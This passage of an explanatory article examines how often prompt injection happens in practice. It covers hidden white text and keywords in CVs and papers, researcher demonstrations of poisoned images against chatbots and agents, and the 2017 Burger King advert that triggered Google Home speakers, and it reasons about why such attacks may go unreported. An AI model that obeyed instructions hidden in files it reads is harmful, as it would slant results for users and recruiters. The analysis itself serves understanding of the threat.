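Job applicants do something similar by hiding text in their CVs. The staffing company ManpowerGroup told The New York Times in 2025 that it found hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly a tenth of those it scanned with AI. Not all of this is prompt injection, since a hidden list of programming languages, for example, isn't an instruction. Applicants were adding invisible keywords to get past simpler screening software long before employers used chatbots.

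These figures also count only attempts. Neither report shows how many papers got better reviews or how many applicants got interviews. But the figures do show that ordinary people with a modest motive will try this kind of attack, which in most cases required only a word processor.

### Has anyone used images or recordings?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious attack on a chatbot's user through a poisoned image or recording. The attacks on Bard, Comet, the Gemini CLI and coding agents were demonstrations by researchers, some of whom sell security products. Jailbreak images that users upload for their own purposes don't count either.

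Sound has one well-known precedent from before chatbots. In April 2017 Burger King broadcast a television advert in which an actor said "OK Google" and asked what the Whopper burger was. This activated Google Home speakers in viewers' living rooms, which began reading aloud from Wikipedia's article on the burger. Google stopped its speakers responding to the advert within hours. By then people had added joke ingredients to the article, so Wikipedia editors as well as the advertiser could influence what the speakers said.

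The advert used ambient delivery on a large scale, without the speaker owners' permission. But it was audible, its purpose was obvious, and the speakers only answered a question. It shows that a company was willing to address other people's devices for publicity. It isn't evidence that anyone has hidden a command in a recording to rob or mislead a chatbot user.

Easier alternatives may explain part of the absence. An applicant can add white text to a CV in a minute, and an attacker who can succeed that way has little reason to compute a perturbation. This explains the lack of perturbations better than the lack of pictures containing written words, which are almost as easy to make as white text.

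Attacks through media are also harder to find. A journalist can search thousands of PDF papers for a suspicious phrase, even if the text is hidden. Searching photographs the same way would require running text recognition on every picture, and would still miss any perturbations. A chatbot service that kept only the conversation's text would have the strange reply but not the image or recording that caused it, and the victim of a slanted answer might never complain.

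How much the absence tells us depends on how likely each attack is to become public. If each of $n$ separate attacks has a chance $q$ of being recognised and reported, the chance of hearing about none of them is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 1%, there is a 13% chance that 200 attacks would all stay unknown, but almost no chance that 1,000 would. If $q$ is 0.1%, the chance for 1,000 attacks rises to 37%. Nobody knows the value of $q$, and it surely differs between attacks. A phishing link sent to thousands of people would probably reach someone who recognised it, so the lack of reports is fair evidence against a large, crude campaign. It is much weaker evidence against a single altered photo in a job application, where only a recruiter and a chatbot are likely to see the file.
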